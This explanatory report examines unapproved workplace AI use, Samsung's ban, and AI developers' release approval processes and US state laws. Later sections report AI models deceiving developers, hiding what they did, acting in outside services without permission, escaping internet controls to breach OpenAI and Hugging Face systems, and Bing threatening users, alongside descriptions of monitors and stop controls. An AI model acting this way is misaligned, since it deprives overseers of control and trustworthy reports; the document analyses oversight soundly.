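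Staff seem to be confused about the rules at least as often as they evade them. More people had used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to than had broken a policy. When employees were asked whether their employer had a policy on generative AI, 19% did not know, 41% said it had none, 34% said it had a policy that guides use, and 6% said it had a ban.

The answers could overstate or understate misuse. "Company information" could mean a customer database or a published price list. Employees without a policy can hardly break one, so the 44% partly reflects how many employers have written rules. Although the survey was anonymous, KPMG warns that people may have under-reported behaviour that looks bad.

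Companies that sell workplace technology produce many of the other figures. Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant to employers, worked with LinkedIn to survey 31,000 people in 2024 and reported that 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that two-thirds of office workers secretly use banned AI tools. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. The tags on these two stories name the technology vendors PagerDuty and Ricoh, which probably supplied the numbers.

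The two-thirds figure is hard to reconcile with the Melbourne survey, in which only 6% of employees reported a ban. Bans may have spread since then, or respondents may have counted any tool missing from an approved list as banned. A tool that nobody has assessed is a different problem from one that the employer has forbidden, and a gatekeeper can't tell which to fix from a single percentage that covers both.

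### Records from machines, networks and breaches

A firm can count connections from its network to known AI services without relying on workers to report their use honestly. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes the limits of this count. The connections are encrypted, often pass through content delivery networks shared with unrelated websites, and do not reveal which program opened them. The count leaves out laptops used outside the office network and models that run on the laptop itself. Personal and company accounts may also use the same web address, so the count can mix approved and unapproved use.

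Canale and Soulis quote a vendor that checked nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server, a small program that connects an AI tool to files or other services. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory. The vendor also reports that security teams see about a third of the AI in use in their organisation. If the same were true of unsafe systems, an approval gate could stop at most about a third of them, however good its reviewers were. But the vendor benefits from making the gap look large, and developers probably install far more of these tools than most staff do.

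Software can look for AI agents on a laptop, but agents are hard to recognise by what they do, because ordinary installers also contact remote services and run commands. Canale and Soulis built a free Windows tool, Agent Detector, that also checks the services a program contacts against a list of known AI providers. They tested it five times on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and a set of harmless programs. Two simple rules based on behaviour alone wrongly flagged every harmless program that acted like an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of those programs and found every agent in most runs.

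Scans detected an agent less often when it worked only intermittently, about one time in three. The tool scans every hour, so if scans were independent, it would have a 96% chance of catching such an agent at least once in an eight-hour day, but only 56% if the agent ran for two hours. A program on a fixed schedule could run between scans every time. The tool also misses undeclared relays that hide the AI provider, and agents that run in the cloud. The test was small, and the tool's developers ran it.

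Breach records show some of the harm that surveys cannot. In IBM's 2025 study, as Canale and Soulis report it, one in five breached organisations had a breach involving shadow AI. Those with high levels of shadow AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. IBM sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. The extra cost may also not be due to shadow AI, since organisations that lose track of their AI tools probably have other weak controls.

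IBM's figure also covers only organisations that discovered a breach, so it doesn't measure the risk for firms in general. Only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI, so many of the others might not have recognised shadow AI's role in their breaches. And a breach study leaves out harm that involves no lost data, such as when a manager rejects job applicants because a chatbot misread their records.

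### Samsung's ban and what replaced it

Kim (2023) reported in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* that Samsung Electronics had let engineers use ChatGPT to help fix source code before its best-known leak. In April 2023, Samsung's chip division found three cases in which engineers had put sensitive material into ChatGPT, including source code and meeting minutes. At the time, ChatGPT stored conversations by default, and OpenAI could use them to train its models. Jo (2023) reported in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* that it was unclear whether any of the material had reached other users.

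Samsung's chip division restricted generative AI tools, though accounts differ on whether it banned them outright. The company explicitly banned them in a different division, Device eXperience (DX), which makes phones and appliances. From 1 May, DX staff could not use generative AI on company computers, tablets or phones. In a memo, Samsung also asked them not to enter anything related to the company when using the tools on their own devices. Staff who misused the tools risked losing their jobs, according to *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023).

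Samsung could enforce its AI ban on company machines, but on employees' phones it had to rely on the threat of punishment. Neither Jo nor Kim reports any way the company would have noticed a breach there. In a survey of the DX division that April, 65% of respondents thought such tools could pose a security risk.

Samsung called the ban temporary and promised tools of its own. It encouraged staff to use its in-house AI platform, Gauss, and did not officially open the DX division to outside services until 12 June 2026. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, reported that staff could now choose among those three services, and that Samsung would keep using Gauss because it connects to the company's internal systems.

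*OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT Enterprise customer* (Lee, 2026) reports that by 22 June Samsung had also agreed a deal for ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to cover all its employees in Korea and DX staff worldwide. In August, Shaik (2026) reported in *Samsung's chip division is using Claude AI to speed up development* that System LSI, a unit of the chip business, had started using Claude Code, another coding agent. Engineers in the chip business, where the leaks happened, could now use an outside AI tool with the company's permission.

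The company's main reason was to speed up its work, and its executive chairman had been pressing for wider use of outside AI. The products had also changed, as ChatGPT Enterprise comes with data protection and access controls that an engineer's personal account in 2023 did not have. Jo, Kim, Nam and Lee give no count of leaks during the ban, so the case cannot show whether the ban worked.

### Bans, blocks and approved tools

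The Melbourne survey appears to show that bans backfire. Among AI users, 67% of those whose employer bans generative AI had put company information into a public tool, compared with 56% where a policy guides its use, 38% where the worker was unsure whether a policy existed, and 33% where there was no policy. KPMG suggests that outright bans may be ineffective.

The figures do not show whether bans affect how often staff upload sensitive information. Some firms ban the tools because of a leak, as Samsung did. Banks and chip makers may be more likely to impose bans, and their staff have more sensitive information to upload. The percentages also cover only people who use AI, and under a ban those are mostly people willing to break the rule.

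Suppose two firms each employ 1,000 people. The firm without a policy has 700 AI users, 33% of whom (231 people) have uploaded company information. The firm with a ban has 250 users, 67% of whom (about 168 people) have done so. The ban has cut the number of people uploading by more than a quarter, although the rate among users has doubled. At these rates, a ban reduces the number of people uploading if it cuts the number of AI users by at least just over half.

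Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as the baseline, though any such result depends on what the modeller assumes about obedience. The survey cannot show whether real bans have this effect, but rules do deter some people. Of the 27% of employees who never use AI at work, 14% said one reason was that the tools were not approved or allowed, which is about 4% of all employees.

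The other responses fail in different places:

| Response | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Written ban | Use by staff who know and follow the rule | Personal devices |
| Network blocking | Known AI sites on office networks | Mobile data, home networks, new sites, models on the laptop |
| Approved tool behind a company login | Leaks through personal accounts, if staff switch | Staff who prefer another tool |
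| Logging | Nothing directly, but reviewers can find misuse afterwards | Anything outside the logged tool |
| Training | Mistakes about what the rules allow | Deliberate rule-breaking |

Training has to include senior executives, who were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls in a survey reported in Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026). If logging makes staff feel watched, they may switch to using AI on their phones. Agent Detector is designed with this risk in mind, so it does not read content or block anything, and it shows the user a notice to acknowledge.

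Providing an approved tool is the most appealing response because it gives staff what they wanted, but the evidence above does not show that it reduces unapproved use. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of AI users chose free public tools and 42% chose tools from their employer. At least 12% must therefore use both, or about 29% of those who use an employer's tool. These people may use public tools less than they otherwise would, or for harmless tasks, and some employers allow them to.

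A firm could cheaply test whether an approved tool reduces the use of unapproved ones by giving it to randomly chosen teams first and comparing how often teams with and without it visit public chatbots from company machines over the following months. Samsung opened its divisions to outside AI at different times, which would allow a rougher comparison if it kept records of those visits. Both tests would miss use on personal phones, so the firm would also need an anonymous survey.

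Even if all staff switched to the approved tool, that would solve only part of the safety problem, because a company login protects the data but does not check the work staff do with the tool. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of AI users had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

Approved agents can also produce unapproved software. Codex lets staff without engineering skills build internal applications and automated workflows, which Lee reports as a benefit. Canale and Soulis worry that some of these tools may use AI agents themselves and make further tools. In their model, the number of tools grows exponentially when agents create them faster than the organisation retires them. For example, if every 100 tools produced ten new ones a month and the IT department retired five, the total would grow by 5% a month, or about 80% in a year.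 These numbers are invented, and Canale and Soulis stress that their model is an argument, not a measurement.

### Agents that use an employee's own accounts

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) describes it as a competitor to Meta's personal agent, Muse. Each dot has its own cloud computer, works around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* that dots work with Slack and Microsoft Teams. They can also schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that subscribers worldwide to ChatGPT Plus,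 a plan for individuals, could have a dot.

Suppose an employee pays for Plus and connects a dot to her work email. Her employer approved the email system years ago and has bought nothing new, so no purchasing review takes place. The dot runs on OpenAI's computer and exchanges data directly with the email provider, so its traffic does not cross the office network and a scan of her laptop finds nothing. A caseworker in a public body could give an agent access to claimants' records in the same way.

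OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that the user also decides what the agent may do without asking. That makes sense for someone's own shopping, but at work it means one employee sets the limits on an agent handling information that belongs to the firm, its clients or the public.

An employer can best intervene when an employee connects their email account to an outside app. The app usually needs the email provider to issue a token, a digital key that lets it act for the user. Business versions of Microsoft's and Google's services let administrators require their own approval first. This approval controls access instead of spending, and it is enforced automatically because the app cannot act through that connection without the token.

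According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators of a company workspace can decide who may use each connected app and when ChatGPT asks before using one. But OpenAI notes that each user's existing Google or Microsoft permissions still apply, so an agent may reach every file the employee can open, including those in folders shared too widely. The workspace settings also do not govern an employee's personal subscription.

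An agent with its own computer may not need a token if an employee gives it her password and it logs in through a web browser. The employer can prevent this by accepting logins only from devices it manages. The employer would still have to deal with an employee who forwards documents to a personal address and lets the agent work on them there.

Some firms now keep a central register of agents. Microsoft (2026), which sells one called Agent 365, announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May, including some that run on other companies' products. The total does not show how many agents are unregistered. A firm could find some of them by listing the outside apps that hold access tokens for its email and files, then checking which agents on that list are missing from its register.

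## Release boards inside AI developers

An employer can keep an AI agent out of its email system, but only the company that trained the model can decide whether to release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have an internal approval process for new models, with tests, written thresholds, a committee or officer who reviews the evidence, and a senior person who decides.

A release board's decision applies to every customer, so a mistake can affect all of them. Suppose 1,000 departments each review the same faulty tool, and each review has a 10% chance of missing the fault. About 100 departments will deploy it. If they all rely instead on one review by the developer with the same miss rate, there is a 90% chance that no department gets the tool and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. A developer can put far more effort into one review than a department can, so it should miss faults less often,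 but a miss will be much harder to contain.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's own rules on dangerous abilities. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

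OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests that serve as proxies for dangerous abilities, with score levels set in advance. It also weighs evidence from expert testers and outside evaluators, then makes an overall judgment. It treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools and prompts may reveal more. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was.

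Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month.

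The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI safety leaders, reviews the evidence and can recommend release, more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees the process and has had the power to delay releases since 2024. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the leaders have formal authority, but the advisory group has much of the real authority because it has the information. The leaders are also responsible for revenue and launch dates, so they have the strongest incentive to overrule the group on the most valuable models.

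Safety approval now happens at more than one stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before moving to the next stage.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required both the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a release, and let staff report breaches anonymously. Requiring two approvals is safer than requiring one, though the officer works for the chief executive. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires an internal governance body to accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a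 research group that evaluates advanced models, found thresholds in nine developers' policies, including Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's.

The developers write these thresholds and can rewrite them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. Updating rules that old makes sense, but the same freedom lets a company loosen a rule that its next product would break. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has promised to publish material changes to its legal framework, with reasons, within 30 days, but outsiders cannot block them.

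### Microsoft's test of Bing in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint approval process before most of these rules existed. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (2023), written for the UK's AI safety summit, describes a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes dated from 2021. The board reviewed the most capable models before release, and Microsoft reported using it for several, including GPT-4.

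In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained an unreleased version of GPT-4 (*OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, Roose, 2024). He had been told that Microsoft did not get the joint board's approval first. He also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it heard that Bing was behaving strangely towards users.

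Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later said that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the joint board had approved them only afterwards. FedRAMP also approved GCC High after agencies had started using it, but FedRAMP at least knew about that use.

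Confusion may explain the denial. *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot 'Sydney' for years* (Warren, 2023) reported that Microsoft had been testing a chatbot based on older models in India since late 2020, and a spokesman could easily have confused it with the newer one. That would still be a problem, because a company that cannot quickly establish which model its users were talking to cannot show that anyone approved it.

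Gary Marcus pointed out in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (2023) that a user had complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 that Sydney was misbehaving. Microsoft launched the new Bing to the public in February 2023, and it insulted and threatened some of the people who tried it.

According to *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (Hagey, 2025), OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval by chance, when an employee told one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Sam Altman, the chief executive, nor Greg Brockman, the president, had mentioned it during the meeting. Around the same time, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one.

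Hagey also describes a disagreement over whether GPT-4 Turbo, an updated model, needed a new review by the joint board. Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided it did not. When she checked with the company's top lawyer, he did not confirm this.

Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then had to reinstate him, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that concerns about product safety were not the reason for it. That finding does not address Toner's claim, because the directors could have dismissed Altman for other reasons and still have received a wrong account of what the joint board had approved.

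The joint board's approval process failed to cover every deployment. Microsoft could run the model on its own computers, so it had no technical need for the joint board's consent, and the directors who might have objected relied on executives to tell them about the breach.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users asked (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model tried to hide what it had and had not done during tasks and acted in other companies' services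 without asking permission.

The capability thresholds do not seem to explain the decision, because GPT-6 Astra had already crossed the highest one and OpenAI released it with extra safeguards. GPT-6.1 fell short on its behavior. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for loss of control, which take account of a model's ability to deceive, but OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. A gatekeeper that only checked scores against fixed thresholds might therefore have let GPT-6.1 through. But a company that relies on judgment can be more lenient next time without breaking any published rule.

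Altman, or someone acting for him, presumably made the decision. Jain defended it in public, but under OpenAI's rules she and the advisory group could only have recommended it.

OpenAI was under pressure both to release GPT-6.1 and to hold it back. Its annual developer conference was about to start, and Gangwar thought it could have announced the model there. OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 to be much better at working without human help, which is what customers pay for. But one of its models had broken into another company's systems in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in some training and an open-ended hold on its largest planned run. After another breach on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and it had not resumed when it shelved GPT-6.1.

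Refusing to release GPT-6.1 also did OpenAI fairly little harm, because nobody outside the company depended on the model and OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old. FedRAMP had neither advantage with GCC High.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after GPT-6.1 was due. The new version number could mean that the company fixed GPT-6.1, trained a different model or accepted a lower score on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The best way to tell would be to compare both models' results on the same tests.

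Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection is strong, because another company, or OpenAI in a worse financial year, may decide differently. As in the other cases, though, an outside regulator would need the same access as the developer to reach an independent view. OpenAI's staff found the deception because they had the model, the tests and the records of what the model had done.

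### Use before release, customers' products and open copies

A release board cannot protect anyone from a model that the developer never submits for release. The July breach happened during an internal test of hacking ability. A model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI had no plans to release.

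Internal use can also be more ambitious than anything customers do. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on a single mathematics problem. Models deployed internally can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around oversight.

OpenAI has since strengthened its internal controls. It now monitors all staff use of frontier models with tools, and estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

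The breach on 20 September was an early test of this system. An agent in training exploited a badly configured internet address service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. If the alert counted as top priority, that was about five times the limit. OpenAI has also built a central control system for research that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function, and the models stop if the control system itself fails. 日本時事新聞 adds that, in the research stage, the monitoring pages security staff and stops the work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. If that works as described, a similar breach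 should end much sooner.

Anthropic also reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

After release, customers connect the model to their own data, instructions and tools, in combinations the board never tested. The developer can still monitor how customers use a model that runs on its own computers. OpenAI's investigators look for people who use its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and can compare evidence across accounts. They are much less likely to notice a benefits office whose assistant misreads payslips, because that customer is doing nothing suspicious. They also cannot tell whether an employee using the model has their firm's approval.

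The developer's updates can cause drift too. OpenAI may run lighter tests when it updates a model, and every six months it decides whether its safety report on its most capable models needs revising. It does not consider a revision necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This is sensible because the new model will get its own report, but if the release is delayed, as GPT-6.1's was, the old report can stay out of date for longer than intended.

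Once a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it cannot withdraw the copies, see how people use them or stop anyone from removing the safeguards with further training. The release decision therefore has to account for the most dangerous version someone could make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested for this before releasing its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking, and it still fell short of o3, an OpenAI model that was itself below the High threshold. This is the right kind of test, although outsiders with better methods or more money may later make the model more capable.

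### What outside reviewers can see

In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims of their own was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

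These reasons matter more than the verdict. A conclusion that a model is safe because it is weak does not carry over to a stronger model, whereas one based on good safeguards might. METR also learned something important from the unpublished examples, so someone who read only the public report would have been too confident.

METR was judging an argument about risk, and a review like that could miss a skipped approval. A newer arrangement at OpenAI has a better chance of finding one. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workplace, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for settling disputes. The Major Projects Authority learned how bad things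 were at Universal Credit by talking to staff. But the assessors' access is voluntary, so OpenAI could end it.

OpenAI wants stronger evidence at an earlier point as well. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on the day it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The paper calls full safety cases an aspiration for now. A documentation rule would at least apply to models like the one that broke into Hugging Face, which no release board would have seen.

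### Would the state laws catch a bypass?

Three US states have turned parts of these voluntary systems into legal duties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) sets out the California and New York duties, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audit.

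| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | From 2028 |

California and New York both require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. New York has opened a register for these developers. California's law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so a company that trains an equally capable model with less computing could fall outside the law.

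California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company these laws cover, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a fine alone would not make a company give up an important launch, though the publicity might.

In California, a developer that breaks its own published framework also breaks the law. That rule would have made it illegal to skip the joint board in the Indian test if the published framework had required the board's approval. But without enforcement, the rule's effect depends on how likely someone is to discover a breach, and most of the reporting rules would not help with that. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developer in dangerous ways. A missed approval or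 a chatbot that insults people does not fit any of these categories, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would help no more than a 15-day one.

California's whistleblower protection is more useful here. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally and to pass those reports to directors every quarter. This is close to a formal version of the hallway conversation. It would not have protected everyone who knew about Bing, though, because many of them worked on something else and some worked for Microsoft.

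Developers must also send California regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These give the state some information about models before release, but the developers write the summaries themselves, much as American agencies rate their own IT projects.

Of these duties, only the Illinois audit brings in an outside reviewer every year. CPO Magazine describes it as an audit of security safeguards, and an auditor who only read policies and interviewed managers could easily miss a bypass. A better method would be to compare the records of which model versions had answered users with the list of approvals. Any version that answered users before it was approved would be a bypass, and the auditor could find it without anyone admitting it. If breaches were spread evenly over the year, a yearly audit would find them about six months late on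 average, whereas Microsoft took about a year and a half to acknowledge the test in India.
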